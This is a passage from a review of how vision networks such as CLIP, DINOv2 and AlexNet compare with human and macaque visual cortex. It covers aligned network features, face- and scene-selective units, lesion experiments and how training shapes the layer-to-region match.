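In the resulting pictures, patches with similar eigenvector values have similar colours. Foreground objects of many kinds share one colour in layer 5 of CLIP, layer 6 of DINOv2 and layer 8 of MAE, counting from 0. By layer 9 of CLIP, different categories of object have different colours. In the earliest layers of CLIP and DINOv2, the colour is the same whatever the photograph shows, and each layer forms its own cluster, so these groups reflect which layer a patch comes from and very little of its content.

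Yang and colleagues compared the eigenvectors of each CLIP layer with human-drawn outlines. They scored the match by intersection over union, averaged over the labels. For foreground and background, the score reaches about 0.6 at layer 4 and stays near that level until layer 10. For 20 object categories, it is about 0.2 at layer 4 and peaks at about 0.5 at layers 9 and 10.

The score of 0.5 with 20 categories plus background is much further above a trivial answer than the 0.6 with only foreground and background. If the foreground fills a third of each photograph, labelling everything as background scores 0.67 for the background and 0 for the foreground, an average of 0.33. With 20 categories plus background, the same labelling would average only about 0.03.

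Yang and colleagues use the true labels to score a segmentation they call unsupervised. They average the eigenvector values of all patches with a given label to get that label's centre, then assign each patch to the most similar centre. A patch that isn't similar enough to any centre becomes background. They try ten cut-offs for each layer and report the best score. The scores therefore show that patches with the same label lie close together, but not that the clustering would have found the labelled groups without the labels.

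The comparison between layers is more reliable because every layer gets the same help. The foreground score levels off at layer 4 while the category score is still rising. This is good evidence that CLIP separates objects from their surroundings before it separates kinds of object.

Yang and colleagues also followed individual patches from layer 3 to layer 4. They compressed the eigenvectors into a two-dimensional picture, drew circles around five clusters in each layer (A0 to A4 and B0 to B4), and counted how many patches went from one circle to another. The largest differences between foreground and background were:

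| From layer 3 to layer 4 | Foreground patches | Background patches |
|---|---|---|
| A0 to B0 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| A1 to B0 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| A3 to B3 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| A4 to B4 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

Of the foreground patches that start in A1, 44% end up in B0, compared with 16% of the background patches. Patches that start in the same cluster tend to end up in different places depending on whether they belong to an object. DINOv2 shows a similar split one layer later. The exact percentages depend on where the circles lie, and many patches land outside all of them. At layer 4, about 80% of the foreground patches that started in A3 are outside all five circles.

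### Do the groups correspond to brain regions?

Yang and colleagues group patches, although their abstract describes clusters of channels that correspond to distinct brain regions. They predict each group's effect on the brain by applying the voxel weights β to its average patch. In these predictions, foreground patches raise the response of V1 to V4 and the FFA and lower that of the place regions OPA and PPA, while background patches do the reverse. The pattern is similar in all three networks.

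Some of this fits what researchers know about the regions. The place regions prefer scenes, and many of the foreground objects in ImageNet are animals with faces. But a group that activates V1, V2, V3, V4 and the FFA corresponds to a pattern across much of the visual cortex, from the first area to one of the most specialised, rather than to a distinct region.

The reversal for the background also adds little to the evidence from the foreground pattern, because training pushes the shared channels towards an average of zero over all patches. If the foreground covers a third of the patches and averages +2 on some channel, the background has to average −1 to bring the overall average to zero. To the extent that training achieves this, foreground and background will have opposite signs.

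The category groups fit the regions less well. In layer 9 of CLIP, patches of ducks and geese lower the predicted response of later brain regions, and patches of dogs lower that of early regions. Patches of snakes and turtles raise the predicted response of early regions and the FFA, a face region. These patterns differ from each other, but a raised response to snakes and turtles in a face region does not obviously match a concept. Yang and colleagues formed these groups by drawing spheres in a three-dimensional compression of the eigenvectors. The compression distorts distances, so a different one might have produced different groups.

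All of these responses are predictions, since nobody measured the brain's response to a single patch. The model learned from responses to whole photographs, averaging over every patch and layer. That average discards position, so "foreground activates V1" can only mean that foreground patches contribute more to the prediction, wherever they are.

Showing that groups match regions would require counting how often a group's predicted response is highest in one region and low in the others, and comparing that with random groups of patches. The paper reports no such test, and it uses only one participant. Yang and colleagues had used FactorTopy with three people and got less stable layer maps for one of them, so differences between people could matter here too. The analysis could be repeated on the other seven NSD participants.

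### Does the shared brain target make the networks look alike?

Some of the similarity between the networks' channel patterns could come from training the 36 maps to predict the same voxels, which happens before Yang and colleagues compare the patterns. Their argument that a recurring pattern can hardly be an accident would be strong if the networks had reached it independently.

Suppose one network has a channel for faces and another has only a channel for skin colour. Both channels can predict a voxel in the FFA, because faces and skin usually appear together in photographs. Training may then map both to the same shared channel. The two networks' representations of a face patch will look alike, although one network detects the shape and the other the colour. A patch showing a bare arm would reveal the difference, but an average over all foreground patches could easily hide it.

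Training on the shared brain target is unlikely to have created the foreground group, but it may have made the three networks' versions of it look more alike than they are. A linear map can only pass on information already in the layer, and the brain responses contain no labels for individual patches. For foreground patches to look alike in CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, all three networks must therefore have some signal that tends to be higher on objects than on their surroundings.

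As a control, the paper compares segmentation in CLIP before and after alignment. The scores drop slightly after alignment, which shows that foreground and categories were already present in the network and that the brain data did not help to separate them. A second control varies the strength of the eigenvector penalty. Cosines between patches from different networks are near 0 before alignment and higher afterwards, but this is weak evidence about whether the networks were alike to begin with, because the cosines before alignment depend on an arbitrary order of channels.

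Yang and colleagues left out several other controls. They could have repeated the alignment with shuffled brain responses, or with a target unrelated to the brain, such as the brightness and colour of different parts of the photograph, or they could have aligned an untrained network with the trained ones. If any of these controls produced groups that were just as similar across networks, the similarity would come largely from the method. They could also have aligned the networks without any outside target.

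### Shared features without brain data

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, align networks directly. They use the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from captions, like CLIP) and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, called ViT below. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 features. At each training step, the method picks a network i at random, encodes its activity, and uses the resulting feature activity Zᵢ to rebuild the activity of all three networks:

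Loss = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

Here Aⱼ is the activity of network j, and Dⱼ is its decoder. If network i is SigLIP, its features have to describe both SigLIP's own activity and the activity of DINOv2 and ViT on the same photographs.

This method also trains the networks' features to agree, so it is open to the same suspicion as AlignedCut. But it has a test that AlignedCut lacks. On photographs not used in training, one network's features predicted some of the other networks' activity, with an R² above 0, so the networks must share information about new images. Each network's features predicted its own activity better.

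To find out which features are shared, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in each of the three networks, then computed the entropy of the counts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A feature active equally often in all three networks scores 1, one active equally often in two and never in the third scores 0.63, and one active in only one network scores 0. More than 1,000 features scored at or near 1. A second cluster scored around 0.6, which suggests that these features favour two of the three networks. Very few scored below 0.2.

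A feature could be active equally often in each network but on different patches, so the researchers also measured how often a feature that is active in one network is active in the other two on the same patch. This was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for ViT and 27% for DINOv2. For the 100 or so features that contribute most to rebuilding the networks' activity, it was between 50% and 80%. The evidence supports a core of widely shared features and a much larger set that the networks share only in part.

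Thasarathan and colleagues also report that features active in all three networks at once tend to be the most important, with a correlation of 0.63, rising to 0.89 for features that are active in all three at once more than 1,000 times. Some of this correlation is expected because they define importance as a feature's average activity. Features that are active often have a higher average and more chances to be active in all three networks at once.

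### Features found in only one network

The networks differ in the few features with low entropy. Some are active only in DINOv2 and mostly concern geometry: lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes seen at an angle, the top faces of boxes, and the rims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which rewards similar outputs for different views of the same image. SigLIP has features of its own that respond to both a thing and its written name, as one might expect from a network that learned from captions.

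The other networks may still contain these features, even though their codes don't. The autoencoder keeps only the most active features for each patch, so it could drop weak information about perspective in SigLIP. A classifier trained to detect converging lines from SigLIP's full activity would show whether that information is present.

Features can also seem new because the method is unstable. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared features with those of ordinary autoencoders, each trained on a single network, and counted a cosine above 0.5 as a match. Only 23% of the shared features had a match for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT, compared with none for random vectors. They conclude that joint training may find features that separate training misses. However, Fel and colleagues found an average cosine of only 0.54 between two TopK autoencoders trained on the same DINOv2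 data, so many features would fail to match even without joint training. To interpret the percentages, we need to compare them with the overlap between two separate runs on the same network.

### What brain data add

The matched units and the shared dictionary both reveal features that vision networks share, without using brain data. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2025) also finds concepts that recur across networks without such data. It first finds concepts within each vision transformer, then compares the transformers concept by concept instead of giving each pair a single similarity score.

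Brain data can, however, help people interpret the features. On the AlignedCut project page, Yang and colleagues note that raw channels are not comparable across networks and that a person cannot interpret a list of 768 values. A shared dictionary makes the networks comparable, but someone must still work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at pictures. AlignedCut describes a patch by its predicted effect on brain regions such as V1, the EBA and the FFA, whose preferences researchers have studied for other reasons.

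It is unclear whether brain responses are also a good basis for aligning the networks. One person's scans are noisy and give limited information, and aligning to them may discard features that do not help predict the voxels. The geometric features in DINOv2 might be lost this way. Researchers could test this by aligning the same layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE once with brain responses and once with a shared dictionary, then comparing how well each alignment predicts one network's patches from another's in new photographs.

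## Do category-selective units behave like category-selective brain regions?

Encoding models, SAE-BrainMap and AlignedCut all use brain responses to match network features to brain regions. Neuroscientists find the regions themselves with a simpler test, called a localizer, which researchers can also run on a network. They show the network the same pictures that people see in the scanner and keep the units that respond more to one category than to the others. This identifies "face units" or "scene units" without using brain data, and researchers can then check whether those units behave like the FFA or the PPA.

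Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, used the fLoc pictures, with 288 each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled images. They compared each unit's responses to faces with its responses to each of the other five categories, and a face unit had to pass all five comparisons. A unit with an average response of 6 to faces, 7 to bodies and 1 to everything else would fail the comparison with bodies, even though its response to faces is far above its average of 2.2 for the other five categories combined.

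Each position in a convolutional layer counts as a separate unit here, so one channel can have a face unit in the middle of the image but none at the edge.

A preference can also come from incidental features of the pictures, such as the contrast or position of the faces. The selected units therefore count as face units only if they show the same preference on new pictures.

### Networks trained on both faces and objects

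There is some reason to expect separate units for faces. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained on only faces or only objects were poor at recognising the other. Networks trained on both came to process faces and objects in largely separate systems, although their design did not require it. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees.

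Dobs and colleagues conjecture that the brain also has specialised regions because separate processing is a good way for one system to do both tasks. But their networks were explicitly trained to recognise faces, so the separation might depend on the choice to include that task.

### Selective units without category labels

Prince and colleagues removed that decision. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs with Barlow Twins, a method that uses no labels, so the network was never trained to recognise faces, bodies, scenes or words. The network produces a list of features for each of two distorted copies of a photograph. Training pushes each feature towards the same value on both copies, and pushes different features to be uncorrelated with each other.

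The localizer nevertheless found units selective for all four. In layer fc6, 35.7% of the units (about 1,460 of 4,096) preferred one of these categories. Deeper layers tended to have more selective units and stronger preferences. The preferences also held for 400 new pictures, which were in colour and showed a wider range of objects than fLoc's cars and instruments.

The exact rule for choosing units had little effect on how the units behaved. When Prince and colleagues instead chose units that responded at least twice as strongly to one category as to any other, they got more units in some layers and fewer in others, but the average responses to the new pictures were very similar.

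### What lesions remove

If the face units have a distinct function, switching them off should impair recognition differently from switching off the scene units. The network had not been trained to name objects, so to measure these impairments, Prince and colleagues trained one extra layer on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to nearly zero. About 85% of the weights ended up below 0.001 in absolute value, compared with 5% without the penalty, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Recognising a category therefore requires only a small part of the layer.

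With all units intact, the network's top five predictions included the correct category 61.5% of the time on average. Prince and colleagues then set all the face units to zero, without retraining, and measured how this accuracy changed for each category. They did the same with the body, scene and word units.

| Units switched off | Examples of the categories that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face | Dog breeds, seat belt, cradle |
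| Body | Animals, clothing |
| Scene | Places, large objects |
| Word | Insects, padlock, wallet, dust jacket |

When the face units were off, the ten categories that depended most on them lost 53.2 percentage points on average. The same ten gained 2.4 points when the scene units were off instead. Prince and colleagues picked the ten categories using half of the test photographs and measured the losses on the other half, so chance in the selection did not inflate the result. Over all 1,000 categories, the average correlation between the losses from different lesions was only 0.02.

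Switching off random sets of units of the same size produced no meaningful differences between categories. This control matters because switching off many units at once could disrupt later layers regardless of what those units respond to.

Categories that activated a set of units more strongly in the intact network also tended to suffer larger recognition losses without those units. The average correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the differences in loss between categories.

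ImageNet has no category for faces, so the experiment could not show a loss of face recognition like that caused by some brain injuries. It showed that the "face units" are important for recognising dogs and objects that tend to appear with people. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* warns that single-lesion experiments can mislead about function, even when two lesions cause opposite losses. The comparison with random sets of units rules out general damage as the explanation, but it does not show that the face units work together as one system.

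### Fitting the brain with few, positive weights

Prince and colleagues then used the selected units to predict NSD responses in 11 brain regions. They used only face units to predict face regions, only scene units to predict scene regions, and so on. They also required every weight to be zero or positive, and penalised the total weight so that most units had a weight of zero.

An invented example shows why the ban on negative weights makes the test stricter:

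| Photograph | Scene unit | Voxel in the FFA |
|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 0 | 4 |
| Dog | 1 | 3 |
| Kitchen | 3 | 1 |
| Street | 4 | 0 |

The voxel's response is always 4 minus the unit's response. An ordinary encoding model fits a weight of −1 and a constant of 4, and so predicts the voxel perfectly from a unit that responds to the opposite kind of picture. If negative weights are not allowed, the best fit has a weight of 0 and always predicts the mean of 2, for an R² of 0.

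In real data, every set of selective units predicted every region reasonably well under ordinary regression, so scene units looked like a decent model of the face-selective FFA. When the regression was restricted to a few positive weights, the best set for a region was nearly always the one that preferred the same category.

The restrictions also limit, but do not eliminate, a fit's ability to undo a rotation of the network's channels. In the earlier example with face and grass channels rotated by 45 degrees, recovering the grass channel requires subtracting one new channel from the other, which a positive fit cannot do. Recovering the face channel only requires adding them, so a positive fit can still do it, but with a larger penalty on total weight than if it used a real face channel, because it needs two weights of 0.71 instead of one weight of 1.

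Prince and colleagues fitted the weights on 1,000 photographs for each person, chose the best layer with another 1,000, and tested the result on the 515 that everyone had seen three times. They report two correlations between predictions and measurements. The first uses the region's average response to each photograph. The second, a representational similarity analysis, uses how differently the region responds to the two photographs in each of the 132,355 possible pairs.

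| Region | Average response | Similarity between photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FFA-1 (faces) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| PPA (places) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| EBA (bodies) | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| VWFA-1 (words) | 0.28 | 0.41 |

These scores are not comparable with the single-voxel correlations of about 0.2 from SAE-BrainMap, because averaging over a region removes much of the noise and Prince and colleagues had already dropped unreliable voxels. The study's own baselines are a more useful comparison. Selective units from an untrained network and two simple models based on edges and textures all did worse in most regions, and none of the three captured much of the similarity between photographs.

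The word region may score low because neither ImageNet nor NSD contains much text. The network also developed very few body units, although body-selective regions take up a lot of the human visual cortex. Prince and colleagues suspect the reason is that ImageNet has too little variety in poses and social situations.

Prince and colleagues also trained an AlexNet only to identify faces, and it reached about 84% accuracy on people it had not seen in training. It predicted the average response of the FFA worse than the general network's face units did, with a correlation of 0.32 instead of 0.58, even though the fit could use every unit in a layer. This may be because the FFA's features come from learning to tell all kinds of images apart. But it may also be because the test photographs show everyday scenes, which a network trained only on faces had no reason to learn to tell apart. Prince and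 colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the general network also explains how the FFA distinguishes one face from another. Dobs and colleagues found that networks trained on objects recognize faces poorly, which is a reason to doubt that it does.

### A position between modules and distributed codes

Prince and colleagues use these results to argue for a theory they call contrastive coding, which is meant to settle a long dispute about category-selective regions. In the modular view, the FFA is specialised for faces, and its features are unrelated to those of the neighbouring cortex. In the distributed view, the whole pattern of activity across the high-level visual cortex represents every category, and low responses carry as much information as high ones.

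Contrastive coding combines parts of both accounts. The features belong to one shared system because each unit's preference depends on all the images the network has to tell apart and on what the other units already do. This explains why researchers can detect information about nearly any category almost anywhere in high-level visual cortex. But a category can be read from a few strongly active units, which explains why local damage causes specific losses. A scene region may contain information about faces that the brain doesn't use to recognise them.

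The experiments show that such a system can produce face, body, scene and word units without being given the categories, but not that the brain learns this way. An AlexNet trained with ordinary object labels also developed selective units and gave similar predictions of brain responses. Prince and colleagues count that training as contrastive too, since it also teaches a network to tell many kinds of image apart. This definition is so broad that the theory is hard to distinguish from the claim that varied photographs are enough to produce selective units.

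### Known preferences of the FFA and PPA

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, compared units and regions without fitting any weights. They searched eight ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different label-free method, for units that preferred faces to both objects and scenes, or scenes to both faces and objects. In the last layer, 3.6% of the units were face-selective and 3.2% were scene-selective. Both groups kept their preferences on two other image sets, but units from earlier layers did not.

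They then scanned 32 people looking at 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions, chosen to bring out effects that earlier brain studies had reported. For each condition, they compared the face units' average response with the FFA's, and the scene units' average response with the PPA's.

The correlation between the responses of the units and the brain regions across the 40 conditions was 0.73 for faces and 0.93 for scenes, averaged over the networks. Without the preferred category, it was 0.59 and 0.83. The units therefore resemble the regions in more than their preference for faces or scenes. For example, a scene unit's weaker responses to furniture, tools and animals tend to follow roughly the same order as the scene region's. The brain measurements were almost perfectly reliable, so noise can't explain why the face correlation was only 0.73.

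The 40 conditions also allow a comparison effect by effect:

| Effect in the brain | In the networks |
|---|---|
| The FFA prefers curved textures and objects, the PPA angular ones | Yes, in all eight |
| The FFA prefers animals to objects | Yes |
| The PPA prefers large objects to small ones and to animals | Yes |
| These animal and size preferences persist in unrecognisable versions of the pictures | Yes |
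| The PPA prefers an empty room to its surfaces rearranged, or to one piece of furniture | Yes |
| The PPA prefers an empty room to several pieces of furniture | In three; four show the reverse |
| The PPA prefers whole scenes to desks and shelves, and these to single objects | Yes |
| The FFA prefers animal faces and illusory faces to objects | Yes |
| The FFA prefers cartoon faces to objects | In one; four show the reverse |
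| The FFA prefers eyes alone to objects | In four; three show the reverse |
| Category matters more than the size of the picture | In four for face units, two for scene units |

A "yes" can mean that only some of the eight networks showed the effect. Janini and Cichy tested each network separately, then calculated how likely it was that so many would show a significant effect by chance. If no network had the effect, more than two significant results out of eight would be unlikely. For example, in the comparison of face units' responses to unrecognisable animals and unrecognisable small objects, the reported probability of 0.0004 corresponds to only three or four networks.

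A line drawing of a face has the shape of a face but lacks the skin, shading and hair of a photograph. A face-selective unit that prefers ordinary objects to such drawings probably relies on some of these missing properties. But the units did generalise to animal faces and to objects that look like faces, so they can't rely on texture alone.

Success with illusory faces is weaker evidence of sensitivity to face shape than it seems. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that face cells recorded in macaques respond to illusory faces more because of the object's parts than because those parts are arranged like a face. The network units may match the FFA on these pictures for a similar reason. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) links such responses to learning about faces and objects together,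 which would fit a system whose face features are not specific to faces.

The training photographs may explain the behavior of the scene units. Janini and Cichy checked 1,000 random ImageNet images and found that about a third showed a scene that a person could walk through, but only 0.2% showed an empty room. A network trained on few images of walls and floors without furniture may come to rely on the furniture. Babies, by contrast, see a lot of walls, doors and ceilings. The sensitivity to size is harder to explain this way, because the training crops covered anything from 8% to 100% of a photograph. The grey border around the smaller pictures may have affected the units.

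Two quite different sets of units can have the same average response, so matching a region's average does not mean that individual units resemble individual voxels. Still, this comparison is a much stricter test of a network than an encoding model is, and the scene units in particular come close to matching the PPA.

### Face units without training

A localizer can also find face units in an untrained network. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and tested the 43,264 units of its last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to other pictures. At their threshold, chance would account for at most about 43.

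These units responded less to scrambled faces, and they preferred faces in four new sets of face pictures. Their number hardly changed when Baek and colleagues made the random weights much smaller or twice as large. The units also allowed the untrained network to detect faces. Faces were not special, since other units preferred objects such as flowers.

This result weakens the case for treating face units as evidence of what a network has learned. Among tens of thousands of random combinations of image features, some will by chance have higher values for faces than for the other categories tested.

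Both later studies checked this by running the localizer on untrained networks. Prince and colleagues found selective units in theirs too, but fewer (14.6% of fc6 instead of 35.7%) and with weaker preferences that did not carry over to the new colour pictures. Janini and Cichy likewise found candidate units in an untrained ResNet-50, but these units lost their selectivity on new pictures.

The random face units of Baek and colleagues may have passed their tests on new pictures because only the faces were new. Prince and colleagues, and Janini and Cichy, also replaced the objects, bodies and scenes that the faces were compared with. A random unit that responds to a light oval on a darker background, for example, would prefer new faces to the old objects, but it might lose that preference when the objects change. If this is right, the studies are compatible, because random networks would contain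 units with a crude preference for faces, and training would produce more of them and make the preference robust.

### Face units in a network that never saw a face

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, separated the effect of training on faces from that of training in general. They removed every image containing a face from AlexNet's training set. The resulting network was not significantly worse at categorising faces or telling them apart. It still developed a set of face-selective units, though one less specific to faces than in a normally trained network.

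Features learned from other things can evidently produce a preference for faces. This fits contrastive coding, in which a face unit is one direction in a space built for all images. It also weakens the case for calling a set of such units a face module, since faces did not influence how the set formed.

Monkeys appear to differ from the network. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques raised for a year by caretakers who wore masks so that the monkeys never saw a face. Brain scans then showed no face regions, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had developed in the usual places. Even after the monkeys began to see faces, their face regions never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

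However, the two results are not fully comparable, because a scan detects a region only if many selective cells lie close together, while a localizer finds selective units anywhere in a layer. The monkeys could have had scattered cells with a weak preference for faces, like the units in the network. But if the monkeys also lacked most face-selective cells, experience of faces matters far more in the brain than in AlexNet.

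### Face cells that respond to other things

Face cells in the brain may not be tuned only to faces. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded from cells in and around the face regions of macaques while the animals looked at hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to objects without faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and simple differences in colour and shape did not explain this link. Responses to these objects also gave information about the cell that responses to faces alone did not.

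If that is right, a face cell measures some property that faces have a lot of and other objects have less of. The finding is a reason not to call either the cells or the units "face detectors", but it makes the match between them more plausible, because we would expect units trained on all kinds of images to have graded responses like these. Prince and colleagues point out that networks trained on ImageNet predicted these cells' responses better than networks trained only on faces.

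A newer experiment limits this conclusion to the first tenth of a second. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They described each picture by 60 numbers derived from AlexNet. For each cell, they computed the direction in that space that increased its response, once from the faces and once from the objects. If the cell measures a single property, the two directions should agree.

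From about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the cells' direction for faces matched their direction for objects. The direction for faces then changed within 20 milliseconds, while the direction for objects stayed the same. In 62% of the cells in one face region, the direction for faces clearly reversed along the two main dimensions. The cells also became sensitive to finer differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes, and their later responses made it easier to identify individual faces when enough cells were available.

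Shi and colleagues interpret this as a switch from detecting a face to working out whose face it is. The units in Prince's network, AlexNet, can't switch because the network processes an image in one pass and gives each unit a single response. They can only resemble the early phase. The fMRI signal is too slow to separate the two phases, so if human face cells switch as those in macaques do, a unit could match the FFA's fMRI responses well but miss the later phase.

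The switch also complicates the use of localizers, which assign each unit or voxel one fixed preference. Grace Lindsay of New York University argues in *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* (The Transmitter) that neuroscientists should abandon the strict idea of fixed tuning.

### Sets chosen by a test and groups found without one

A localizer finds units that pass a test for a category researchers chose in advance, but it can't show that those units form a distinct group. Clustering can, because it groups units by how much they resemble each other, though researchers then have to work out what the units in a group have in common.

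Suppose six units in one network have face preferences of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and six units in another have 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6. A localizer with a threshold of 3.5 finds three face units in each network. In the second network, these units are clearly separated from the rest. In the first, the boundary comes only from the researcher's choice of threshold, and raising it to 4.5 would leave two face units.

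We can't tell from lesions which kind of network we have. Switching off units 4, 5 and 6 in the first network would hurt face recognition more than switching off three random units, even though there is no gap between 3 and 4. Prince and colleagues found large and separate losses, which we would expect from separate groups, but also from a continuous range of preferences cut at some point. They compare the localizer to drawing a boundary through a single population of units.

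By contrast, lesioning the groups that Hod and colleagues found by clustering did not selectively impair recognition of particular object classes. The two results are compatible because they come from different networks, and faces or scenes are much broader categories than ImageNet classes. Together, they show that a network can contain units important for particular categories even if its clusters do not match those categories.

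A direct test would cluster the units of Prince's network by their responses to ordinary photographs, without using the localizer, and measure how much the best-matching cluster overlaps with the face units. Random sets of units of the same size would provide the baseline. Neither Prince and colleagues nor Janini and Cichy report such a comparison. If a cluster closely matched the face units, the network would have a face group that can be found without looking for faces.

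## How much does training decide the match with the brain?

AlexNet can develop face units without seeing a face, and Baek and colleagues found face units in an untrained network with random weights. Training therefore can't fully explain a match with the brain. How much it matters depends on the kind of match. Training can change how well a network's features predict brain responses, which layers hold the features that match each region, and whether units that respond alike sit next to each other. It can change one of these a lot and the others hardly at all.

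### Which layers match which regions

The visual cortex works in stages, so we might expect a network's early layers to match V1 and its late layers to match regions like the EBA. Yang and colleagues measured this using the layer weights that FactorTopy fits for each voxel. They first turn a voxel's weights into an average depth,

depthᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ (l − 1) / (L − 1)

where ωᵢₗ is voxel i's weight on layer l, and L is the number of layers. A voxel that draws only on the first layer has a depth of 0, and one that draws only on the last layer has a depth of 1. They then give each voxel an ideal depth: 0 in V1, 0.33 in V2 and V3, 0.66 in the OPA and 1 in the EBA. The hierarchy slope is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the actual depths from the ideal ones.

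Suppose the average depths at these four levels are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, with the same number of voxels at each level. The best-fitting line rises from 0.29 to 0.71, a slope of 0.42. The slope would be 1 if the layers followed the ideal order exactly, and 0 if every region drew on the same layers.

The table shows some of the results. R² is again for single showings and is not corrected for noise. The last two columns give the two ends of the fitted line.

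| Network | R² | Slope | Depth for V1 | Depth for EBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large, 1 billion images | 0.132 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, base, 140 million images | 0.131 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| CLIP, base, 14 million images | 0.117 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| CLIP, base, 1.4 million images | 0.083 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| DINOv2, base | 0.128 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.123 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
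| ImageNet classifier, base | 0.121 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| MoCo, base | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| MAE, base | 0.128 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| MAE, huge | 0.132 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| SAM, base | 0.111 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| SAM, huge | 0.120 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Apart from the CLIP trained on the fewest images, all the networks have an R² between 0.111 and 0.132, but their slopes range from 0.08 to 0.53. The huge MAE and the large CLIP have the same R², yet the CLIP's slope is more than twice as steep. A network's overall prediction score is therefore a poor guide to where in the network the matching features lie.

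A low slope can have different causes. In the giant DINOv2, even V1 draws mostly on late layers, while in the huge MAE, the EBA draws on layers not far past the middle. An average depth near the middle is also ambiguous, because a voxel with half its weight on the first layer and half on the last has the same depth as one that uses only the middle layer. If all voxels spread their weights evenly over the layers, the slope would be 0 and every depth would be 0.5. The huge SAM is not far from this, so its low slope could mean that its layers all predict any given region about equally well, rather than that they are in the wrong order.

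*Net2Brain*, a toolbox for comparing networks with brain responses, provides some independent support for the expected order in CLIP. In one NSD participant, early CLIP layers predicted low-level regions best and later layers predicted high-level regions best.

### Objective, size or data?

Yang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's order becomes more brain-like as the network grows, while the other networks' order becomes less so. But CLIP's training set also grew at every step, so its results are mostly evidence about data. With network size held constant, ten times as many images raised the slope from 0.11 to 0.32. The slope then rose to 0.50 with smaller patches and another tenfold increase in images. Only the last step used a larger network, along with about seven times as many images, and it added just 0.03.

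The other families are a better test of size because each used the same images at every size. The slope fell steadily as models got larger in DINOv2 (0.41, 0.25 and 0.16), SAM, MoCo and the ImageNet classifiers. In MAE, it rose from 0.32 at base size to 0.37 at large, then fell to 0.20 at huge.

The range from 0.08 to 0.53 also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because CLIP, DINOv2 and SAM were each trained on a different collection of images. The ImageNet classifier, MoCo and MAE were all trained on ImageNet. At base size, their slopes are similar (0.39, 0.33 and 0.32), even though the classifier was trained to name objects, MoCo to match altered copies of an image and MAE to fill in missing pixels.

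SAM is the best evidence that the objective matters. Its training started from an MAE's weights, and its slope is lower than MAE's at every size. Learning to outline objects seems to have weakened the order of the layers and made the features less useful for some regions, though SAM was also trained on different images. In the EBA, the best network for each voxel reaches an average R² of 0.185. Yang and colleagues report that SAM falls short of this by 0.065, MAE by 0.029 and CLIP by 0.015.

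The last layers of CLIP match the body and face regions, the last layer of the ImageNet classifier matches areas in the middle of the hierarchy, and the last layers of DINOv2 and MAE match hardly anything. Yang and colleagues suggest that captions teach more abstract concepts than object labels do, and that the final stage of filling in hidden patches has no counterpart in the brain. Both suggestions are plausible, but the CLIP model they used had also learned from far more images than the classifier.

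### Does a brain-like order protect a network?

Yang and colleagues also argue that networks with a brain-like order forget less when they learn a new task. They continued training four base-size networks on small sets of skin-cancer or satellite photographs, with 50 images per class. Then they measured how well the networks still predicted brain responses.

| Network | Slope before | R² before | R² after skin images | R² after satellite images |
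|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.112 |
| DINOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.113 |
| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.087 |

These numbers don't support the argument, because DINOv2 had the second-highest slope but lost the most predictive ability, while MAE had a lower slope and lost the least. The experiment does show that a short period of further training can remove about a third of a network's ability to predict the brain.

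### Changing one factor at a time

Most comparisons use pretrained networks, which differ from one another in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier surveys for this, including one by Conwell and colleagues. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that training data and objective often matter more for the match with brains than the network's design does.

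Raugel and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch, varying network size, training length or image type to separate their effects. They used the features to predict NSD responses across the cortex, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured responses.

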